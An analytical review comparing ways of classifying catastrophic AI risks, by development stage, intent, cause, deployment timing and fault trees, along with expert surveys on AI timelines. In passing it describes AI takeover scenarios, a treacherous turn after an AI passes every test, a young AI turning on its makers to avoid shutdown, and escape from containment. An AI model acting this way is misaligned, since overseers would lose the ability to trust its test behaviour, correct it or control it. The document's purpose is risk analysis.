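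IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that looks at risks separately. The study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe in that study could be a loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than the end of civilization.

### What the surveys say about dates

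Turchin and Denkenberger took their dates from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They received 352 responses, from 21% of the researchers they contacted. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that this would happen within 45 years, or by about 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years, or by about 2025.

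Turchin and Denkenberger wrongly write that around 10% of researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2023. The year should be about 2025, and the 10% is the average probability researchers gave, not a share of researchers. The average would be 10% if every researcher gave a 10% chance, or if one in ten was certain and the rest thought it impossible.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report on its expert panel after similar criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say AI in 2030 most resembled a "rapid" scenario, but the institute had originally presented the 23% as the probability of that scenario.

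The 2016 survey is especially hard to use for estimating when young AI will arrive, which depends on automating AI research. Respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to do every task better than people in 74 years, but expected automating the job of AI researcher to take about 124 years. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. These answers conflict, since a machine that did every task better than people would also do AI research better. Turchin and Denkenberger's date of 2061 for the earliest self-improving AI is based on the question about every task, which produced the earlier dates.

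The survey's later editions have brought the date much closer. Portfolio gives these years for a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply:

| Year of the survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected time remaining fell by 27 years over these eight years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 edition, also reports a 10% chance by 2027. Anyone still planning around 2061 would greatly overestimate the time left to prepare.

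But expert dates have also moved later. Turchin lists surveys with medians of 2045 in 2009, 2050 in 2012–2013 and 2061 in 2016, though these surveys asked somewhat different questions. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the newest edition of the survey responded, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the progress described in the previous section. When the survey asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later.

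### How far apart the stages are

In their table, Turchin and Denkenberger project a singleton in 2100, 39 years after self-improving AI. But they also write that the steps after self-improvement begins may take only weeks to years. In their conclusion, they add that most of the risks they discuss could happen in less than a decade.

These statements can both hold if the table's dates describe a slow scenario and the decade describes a fast one. In the fast scenario, though, the order of the stages is little help in deciding which defenses are most urgent, and helping with that decision was the main reason for sorting risks by the power of the AI. Suppose self-improving AI will arrive in 2040, give or take 15 years, and a takeover will follow two years later. The uncertainty about both dates is much greater than the gap between them, so people should prepare for both at about the same time.

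Experts used to expect a fairly large gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and these experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching human level. The middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

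Some researchers now doubt that the stages will come in the usual order. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 online poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. Of those polled, 26.2% said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, while 22.3% said the same of artificial general intelligence and 5.9% of superintelligence. The first two figures differ by only about four people, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but it is another sign that AI might begin to improve itself before researchers agree that it is generally as capable as people.

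### Planning for an early date

Turchin argues that the median estimate for when dangerous AI will arrive is the wrong date to plan for. Engineers who look after a bridge need to know the earliest time it might collapse, because by the median time it will have collapsed in half of the possible cases. Similarly, a theory of AI safety finished only by the median date for dangerous AI will be too late half the time. Turchin says we would be dead in those cases if every non-aligned superintelligence caused a global catastrophe, though he thinks this assumption may be too pessimistic.

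There is always some tiny chance that dangerous AI will arrive tomorrow, so Turchin proposes defining the earliest date as the one by which the chance of its arrival reaches 5%. In his reading of the 2016 survey, the chance rises by about 1.25 percentage points a year, so it reaches 5% after four years.

He compares this risk with the risk of a full-scale nuclear war, which by one estimate is around 1% a year. The comparison exaggerates the danger of AI because it compares the chance of a war with the chance that a dangerous system exists. If such a system had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 5% chance of its arrival would mean a 1% chance of catastrophe.

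In a 2021 update in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Turchin (2021) admits that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, were clearly false. This doesn't refute his method, because an event with a 5% chance of happening by a certain date usually won't have happened by then. But the method is hard to test, since a single missed date is weak evidence against it.

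In the update, Turchin used a 10% chance instead of 5% and put the date before 2030. He thought AI able to help build dangerous weapons might appear within five years, while AI that improves itself independently was about ten years away. He needed forecasts of hardware and software to produce these dates, because the stages give only the order.

Reviewers for the journal *Futures*, which published the original paper in 2019, recommended that Turchin remove specific dates because an early date might encourage states to pursue powerful AI. A government that thought its rivals were five years from a decisive weapon might start its own program, so the forecast could reduce the time left to prepare. By 2021 Turchin thought this danger had passed, since states had already committed to AI and others had published similar forecasts.

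An early arrival date for dangerous AI also affects which defenses are worth building. Turchin's plan A is a complete theory of AI safety, which he says would take a decade of mathematical research. If dangerous AI might come sooner, he recommends a plan B that includes confining AI systems, limiting their abilities and controlling them through international agreements. He thinks plan B is much less likely to work but better than nothing.

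The early date is a good reason to add plan B, but usually not to give up plan A. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of working if people have at least ten years and no chance if they have less, while plan B has a 20% chance either way. If there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI will come within ten years, plan A alone works 54% of the time, plan B alone 20%, and both together about 63%, assuming they work independently. Plan B alone would be a better choice than plan A alone only if the chance of an early arrival were above two-thirds.

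### Whether each stage needs its own defenses

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that AI safety must be customized for each level of AI development. The stage hazards partly support this conclusion, because people have to survive every stage, and a perfect defense in one leaves the hazards of the others in place. If people removed every hazard in the example except the 20% hazard for young AI, they would still face a 20% chance of catastrophe.

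But one measure can reduce the hazards of several stages, and this can lower the total risk more than eliminating the hazard of the first stage. In the example, cutting all four hazards by a fifth would lower the total from 33.0% to about 27.0%, while removing only the narrow-AI hazard would lower it to 29.4%.

Denkenberger's research on feeding people without industry could be a defense at more than one stage. It might save survivors if a faulty warning system started a nuclear war, a computer virus stopped the power stations, or an AI that ran all the farms broke down. It wouldn't help against an AI that took the Earth apart. Good computer security could also work at more than one stage, since it makes it harder for criminals to steal an AI and for the AI to escape.

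As with a mature AI's goals, people may have to work on some defenses long before the stage in which they need them:

| Defense | When people have to build it | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can use machines that make viruses | Before such machines are common | Against terrorists, or an escaped AI that needs a laboratory |
| Making an AI accept corrections | Before it can resist changes | While it is young, and after it has taken over |
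| Farms and hospitals that can run without AI | While people still know how to run them | After any long failure of the AI |

For this reason, customizing safety for each stage can't mean waiting for the stage to begin.

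## The same risks sorted by intent, by source and by moment of deployment

Turchin and Denkenberger sort AI risks by the AI's stage of development, so a bug in a power station's software and a bug in an AI that runs the world are at opposite ends of their scheme, even though a careless programmer could cause either. Other researchers sort the risks by causes such as carelessness and malice, or by whether the AI was already in use. Their schemes are more helpful for deciding who should prevent a catastrophe, but less helpful for deciding how soon they need to act.

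### Before and after deployment

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy asks how an AI came to be dangerous. He considers whether this happened before or after deployment, and what caused it. People might make the AI dangerous on purpose or by mistake, something in its environment might do so, or the AI might change itself. He gives examples for all eight combinations:

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
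|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a cyberweapon | A hacker reverses an AI's goal, so it tries to cause cancer instead of curing it |
| By mistake | Designers give the AI goals that conflict with human values | The AI misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | People find an unfriendly AI in a signal from aliens | A cosmic ray changes the one digit that keeps the AI friendly |
| Independently | A self-improving AI develops goals of its own as it grows | The AI passes every test for years, then makes a treacherous turn |

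Timing here means the point an AI has reached in its life cycle, which is separate from how advanced AI has become. Releasing an AI moves it from "before" to "after" without making it any more capable. A superintelligence that its makers are still testing is therefore at an earlier stage than a spam filter that millions of people already use. Turchin and Denkenberger overlook this difference when they describe Yampolskiy's table as a less detailed version of their own.

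Yampolskiy admits that the line between before and after deployment is "very blurry" for self-improving AI. He suggests asking instead whether such a system has reached at least human-level intelligence, which is close to sorting by stage. The line can also be unclear for current systems. During a test, which normally comes before deployment, OpenAI's models attacked and harmed Hugging Face, a company outside the test.

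The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery et al., 2026, *The AI risk repository*), also uses timing. It records whether a human or an AI causes each risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The 2024 paper of the same name reports that the researchers could classify 1,480 of the risks this way. Most of the others were too vague or weren't really risks. For example, one earlier list gave "Governance - Regulation" as a risk without explaining how regulation would do harm.

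Yampolskiy classifies risks by when the AI became dangerous, while the MIT researchers classify them by when the risk occurs. The smile maximizer therefore counts as "before deployment" in Yampolskiy's scheme, because its designers gave it the wrong goal, but "after deployment" in the MIT scheme, because that is when it would do harm.

MIT's timing category, which splits incidents into before and after deployment, doesn't distinguish much among past incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of reported incidents happened before deployment. The true share could be higher, because people outside a company are less likely to hear about these incidents.

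### Accident, misuse and structure

Many researchers divide AI risks into accidents, in which an AI behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which people use AI unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this leaves out harms that can happen when the AI works as intended and nobody means any harm. For example, AI might help a country find its rival's hidden missiles. The rival, afraid of losing them, might then strike first in a crisis, even if no AI took part in the fighting.

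Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend explaining such harms from a *structural* perspective, which examines the incentives and pressures on everybody involved. They apply it to the 2018 Uber crash, which Turchin and Denkenberger blame first on the safety driver and then on the car's poor recognition of pedestrians. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

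Better recognition of pedestrians would therefore have helped little with the brake disabled. More careful engineers might have left it on, but they would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend also changing that pressure, for example through safety regulations that apply to every company.

Structural risk overlaps with accident and misuse rather than forming a third category. Whittlestone and a co-author point out in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that an accident can have structural causes, as the Uber crash did. They think it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, since we can look at any risk from a structural perspective. It is more useful to ask how much a particular risk would fall if people had different incentives.

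"Accident" is also unclear about blame. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant puts negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. A commenter on Whittlestone's post suggests using distinctions from law instead:

| Legal category | What the person knew or wanted |
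|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would be a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance of harm |
| Accident | Couldn't have been expected to know |

An engineer who turned off a brake knowing it might kill somebody would be reckless, as would most of the gamblers in Turchin and Denkenberger's table. An engineer who never thought about the danger would be negligent.

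### Conditions that have to occur together

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a *fault tree*, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. The catastrophe is at the top, and the events that could lead to it are below. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. In their tree, a catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

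- A self-improving AI can become superintelligent.
- Somebody builds such an AI.
- People fail to contain it.
- People fail to make its goals safe.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

If each condition had a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1.6%. More importantly, people could prevent this catastrophe by preventing any one of the conditions. If they had a completely reliable way of making an AI's goals safe, for example, they wouldn't need to contain it. This tree is compatible with Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that there is no single solution, because safe goals wouldn't stop a terrorist with a narrow AI. A larger tree could join both catastrophes with an OR gate.

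Barrett and Baum list four types of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before takeoff, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction. They don't know whether one type would be enough or all four are necessary, so they label the gate joining them "AND/OR?". Suppose each type has an independent 50% chance of failing. If one success is enough, the chance that the AI is unsafe is about 6%. If all four must succeed, it is about 94%. Better estimates for each measure wouldn't help much until somebody found out how the measures work together.

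### Five catastrophes under each scheme

Here are five catastrophes from Turchin and Denkenberger's table, sorted under each scheme. The infrastructure accident comes from a bug that programmers left in power station control software, and the singleton halts because of a similar bug in its original code. The terrorist uses an AI that is already on sale. Only the stages come from Turchin and Denkenberger; the other classifications are based on each scheme's definitions, and some are debatable.

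| Catastrophe | Stage | Yampolskiy | Barrett and Baum | Accident, misuse or structure | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure accident | Narrow AI | By mistake, before deployment | Not covered | Accident | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| AI-assisted bioterrorism | Narrow AI | On purpose, after deployment | Not covered | Misuse | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Young AI's bid for dominance | Young AI | Independently, after deployment | Covered if the AI becomes superintelligent first | Accident | AI, intentional, after deployment |
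| Smile maximizer | Mature AI | By mistake, before deployment | Covered | Accident | AI, intentional, after deployment |
| Halting of a singleton | Mature AI | By mistake, before deployment | Not covered | Accident | AI, unintentional, after deployment |

Four of the five catastrophes are accidents. One of these could happen with the AI we already have, while another, the halting of a singleton, requires a superintelligence that has taken over the world. An official who knew only that both were accidents couldn't tell which one to deal with this year. The two have the same entries in every column except development stage.

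The stage gives no date, but it does tell the official whether the AI that the catastrophe requires already exists.

People would call the smile maximizer an accident because nobody who built the AI wanted it to cover the universe with smiley faces. But the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The AI would expect the smiley faces, so this definition makes the risk intentional. Somebody who searched the database for unintentional risks to find accidents might therefore miss the smile maximizer.

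The young AI is hard to place even within one scheme. Yampolskiy lists the treacherous turn under changes an AI makes independently, but he lists an AI that kills people to protect itself under mistakes. A young AI that turned on its makers to avoid being switched off would fit both. He acknowledges that most of the problems he describes could fit several categories, and says he put each where it was most likely to occur.

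Barrett and Baum's tree leaves out three of the five. The two narrow-AI catastrophes involve no superintelligence. The third, a singleton that halts, is superintelligent but does harm by stopping, and the tree covers only an AI that uses its power to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum deliberately studied a single type of scenario in detail, so their tree can't replace a general classification.

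### What sorting by stage leaves out

An AI system's development stage alone doesn't show who is responsible for a catastrophe. The infrastructure accident and the bioterrorism both involve narrow AI, but better testing might prevent the accident and wouldn't stop the bioterrorism. Victims of the accident might sue a company, while the police would look for the terrorist. Turchin and Denkenberger's columns provide some of this information because they sort by something other than stage.

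A system's development stage also isn't enough to determine which laws apply to it. The European Union's AI Act regulates many systems according to what people use them for and prohibits some uses, so a company that knows only that its product is narrow AI can't tell whether it is legal to sell. The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker estimates that 3% of reported incidents would fall under the Act's prohibitions and 35% would count as high risk.

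Yampolskiy thinks the most dangerous AI is one that somebody makes malevolent on purpose, because its maker could include every other type of flaw. He says very little can be done about this until building such an AI is a crime. That law could work against terrorists with narrow AI, and perhaps against the makers of a young AI. No court could punish a singleton, so the law would have to deter its makers beforehand.

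Sorting by stage can also hide a cause that appears at every stage. Competition led Uber's engineers to turn off a brake. It could lead a company with a young AI to skip safety tests, or to give the AI a goal nobody has had time to check. Later, it could lead companies to get rid of the equipment and staff that people would need if the AI stopped. These look like separate problems in a list of stages, but regulating competition might help with all of them.

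Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to asking why a slope has become steep enough for an avalanche, instead of what set it off. Suppose 20 companies each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe because they cut corners on safety. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 64%. If one company eliminates its risk, the chance falls only to about 62%. If a regulation halves the risk at all 20, it falls to about 40%.

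Such a regulation is easier to make within a country, where legislatures and courts can set rules for every company. No authority can do the same for rival states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work as saying that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and the weapons' speed gave them an advantage. The same difficulty would arise if two states were racing to build a self-improving AI. So the type of institution people need may depend more on who is competing than on how advanced the AI is.

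### Combining the schemes

The schemes mostly sort risks by different properties, so people can use several at once. Turchin and Denkenberger already classify risks by both stage and agency. The MIT researchers could also record the least advanced AI that could cause each risk. This would separate the infrastructure accident from the halting of a singleton, and let anyone search for accidental risks that are already possible.

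A large table would be a poor way to combine these classifications, because eight stages, two entities, two intentions and two times make 64 combinations, and many would be empty. A database can store each risk's stage, entity, intention and time separately, without a cell for every combination. Finding that information would be harder. The MIT researchers set aside 136 risks because the descriptions gave too little information about entity, intent or timing. Many more descriptions probably don't specify how capable the AI would have to be.

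Chin (2025) cites the 2018 table but doesn't include the AI's level among the seven dimensions used to describe risks. Besides intent, entity and polarity, the dimensions are:

- *Competency*: whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing.
- *Linearity*: whether the harm follows from a simple chain of events or from feedback in a complex system.
- *Reach*: whether the harm extends to people outside the activity that causes it.
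- *Order*: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect, such as political unrest after mass unemployment.

These dimensions have some advantages over stages. Competency distinguishes the smile maximizer, which succeeds at the wrong goal, from the singleton that halts, though both are mature AI. Chin can also describe the climate harm from data centers, which depends on their energy use rather than on what the AI can do. Chin also attaches countermeasures to many of the attributes, so people can reuse the countermeasures for new risks. For example, AI companies can guard against intentional harm by checking who their customers are, as banks do.

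Some of the classifications are doubtful. Chin says the harm from biological and other weapons of mass destruction falls mostly on those directly involved, but most victims of a pandemic would have nothing to do with making the pathogen.

The main drawback of sorting risks by intent, entity and timing is that it doesn't show how advanced the AI has to be. In Chin's summary, weapons of mass destruction and a sudden AI takeover differ only in intent and entity. Yet a terrorist might get useful help with such weapons from a narrow AI, while the takeover in Chin's example requires a superintelligence.

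Chin does give some of this information when tracing how each risk could lead to harm, starting from a hazard. For the takeover, the hazard is "AI with superintelligent capabilities". Chin recommends preventing a takeover mainly at the start, for example by halting development when models get close to dangerous levels of automated research. So Chin uses the AI's level to choose a defense, but readers can't sort the risks by it.

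### Whether AI progresses along a single line

One reason to leave out the AI's level is that a system may not have a single level. Chin argues that AI development is too dynamic for fixed categories and prefers dimensions, which researchers have also used in psychiatric diagnosis. This criticism applies to all fixed categories, including "accident" as much as "young AI". But stages have the further problem that they come in an order, which a system might not follow.

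Barrett and Baum describe two systems that would be hard to classify. One is Bostrom's *self-improvement specialist*, which is worse than people at most things but so good at programming and AI research that it could start improving itself. It fits neither Turchin and Denkenberger's definition of narrow AI nor their definition of young AI. People who were waiting for human-level AI as a warning might not notice it in time.

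The other is a *whole brain emulation*, a computer copy of a human brain. Its makers would scan a brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run it. If this worked, the copy would have a person's general abilities from the start, without having been a narrow AI first. It could then become more capable by running on faster computers. Bostrom thinks this route depends less on theoretical insight than on technology such as scanners, so people might learn little from progress in narrow AI about how close emulation is.

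Turchin and Denkenberger partly anticipate this criticism. They mention brain copies as a possible route to human-level AI and allow that an AI could skip steps. This answers the criticism well for the brain emulation, which skips the first stage, but less well for the specialist, which would have the abilities of one stage and the self-improvement of another.

Danger can also increase without any system becoming more advanced. Chin gives the 2010 flash crash as an example of how people can gradually lose control. Automated trading had spread through the market over several years before the crash. The trading programs were all narrow AI at most, and the danger came from their number and their reactions to one another. Tracking only the stage of the most advanced program would not have shown this danger increasing.
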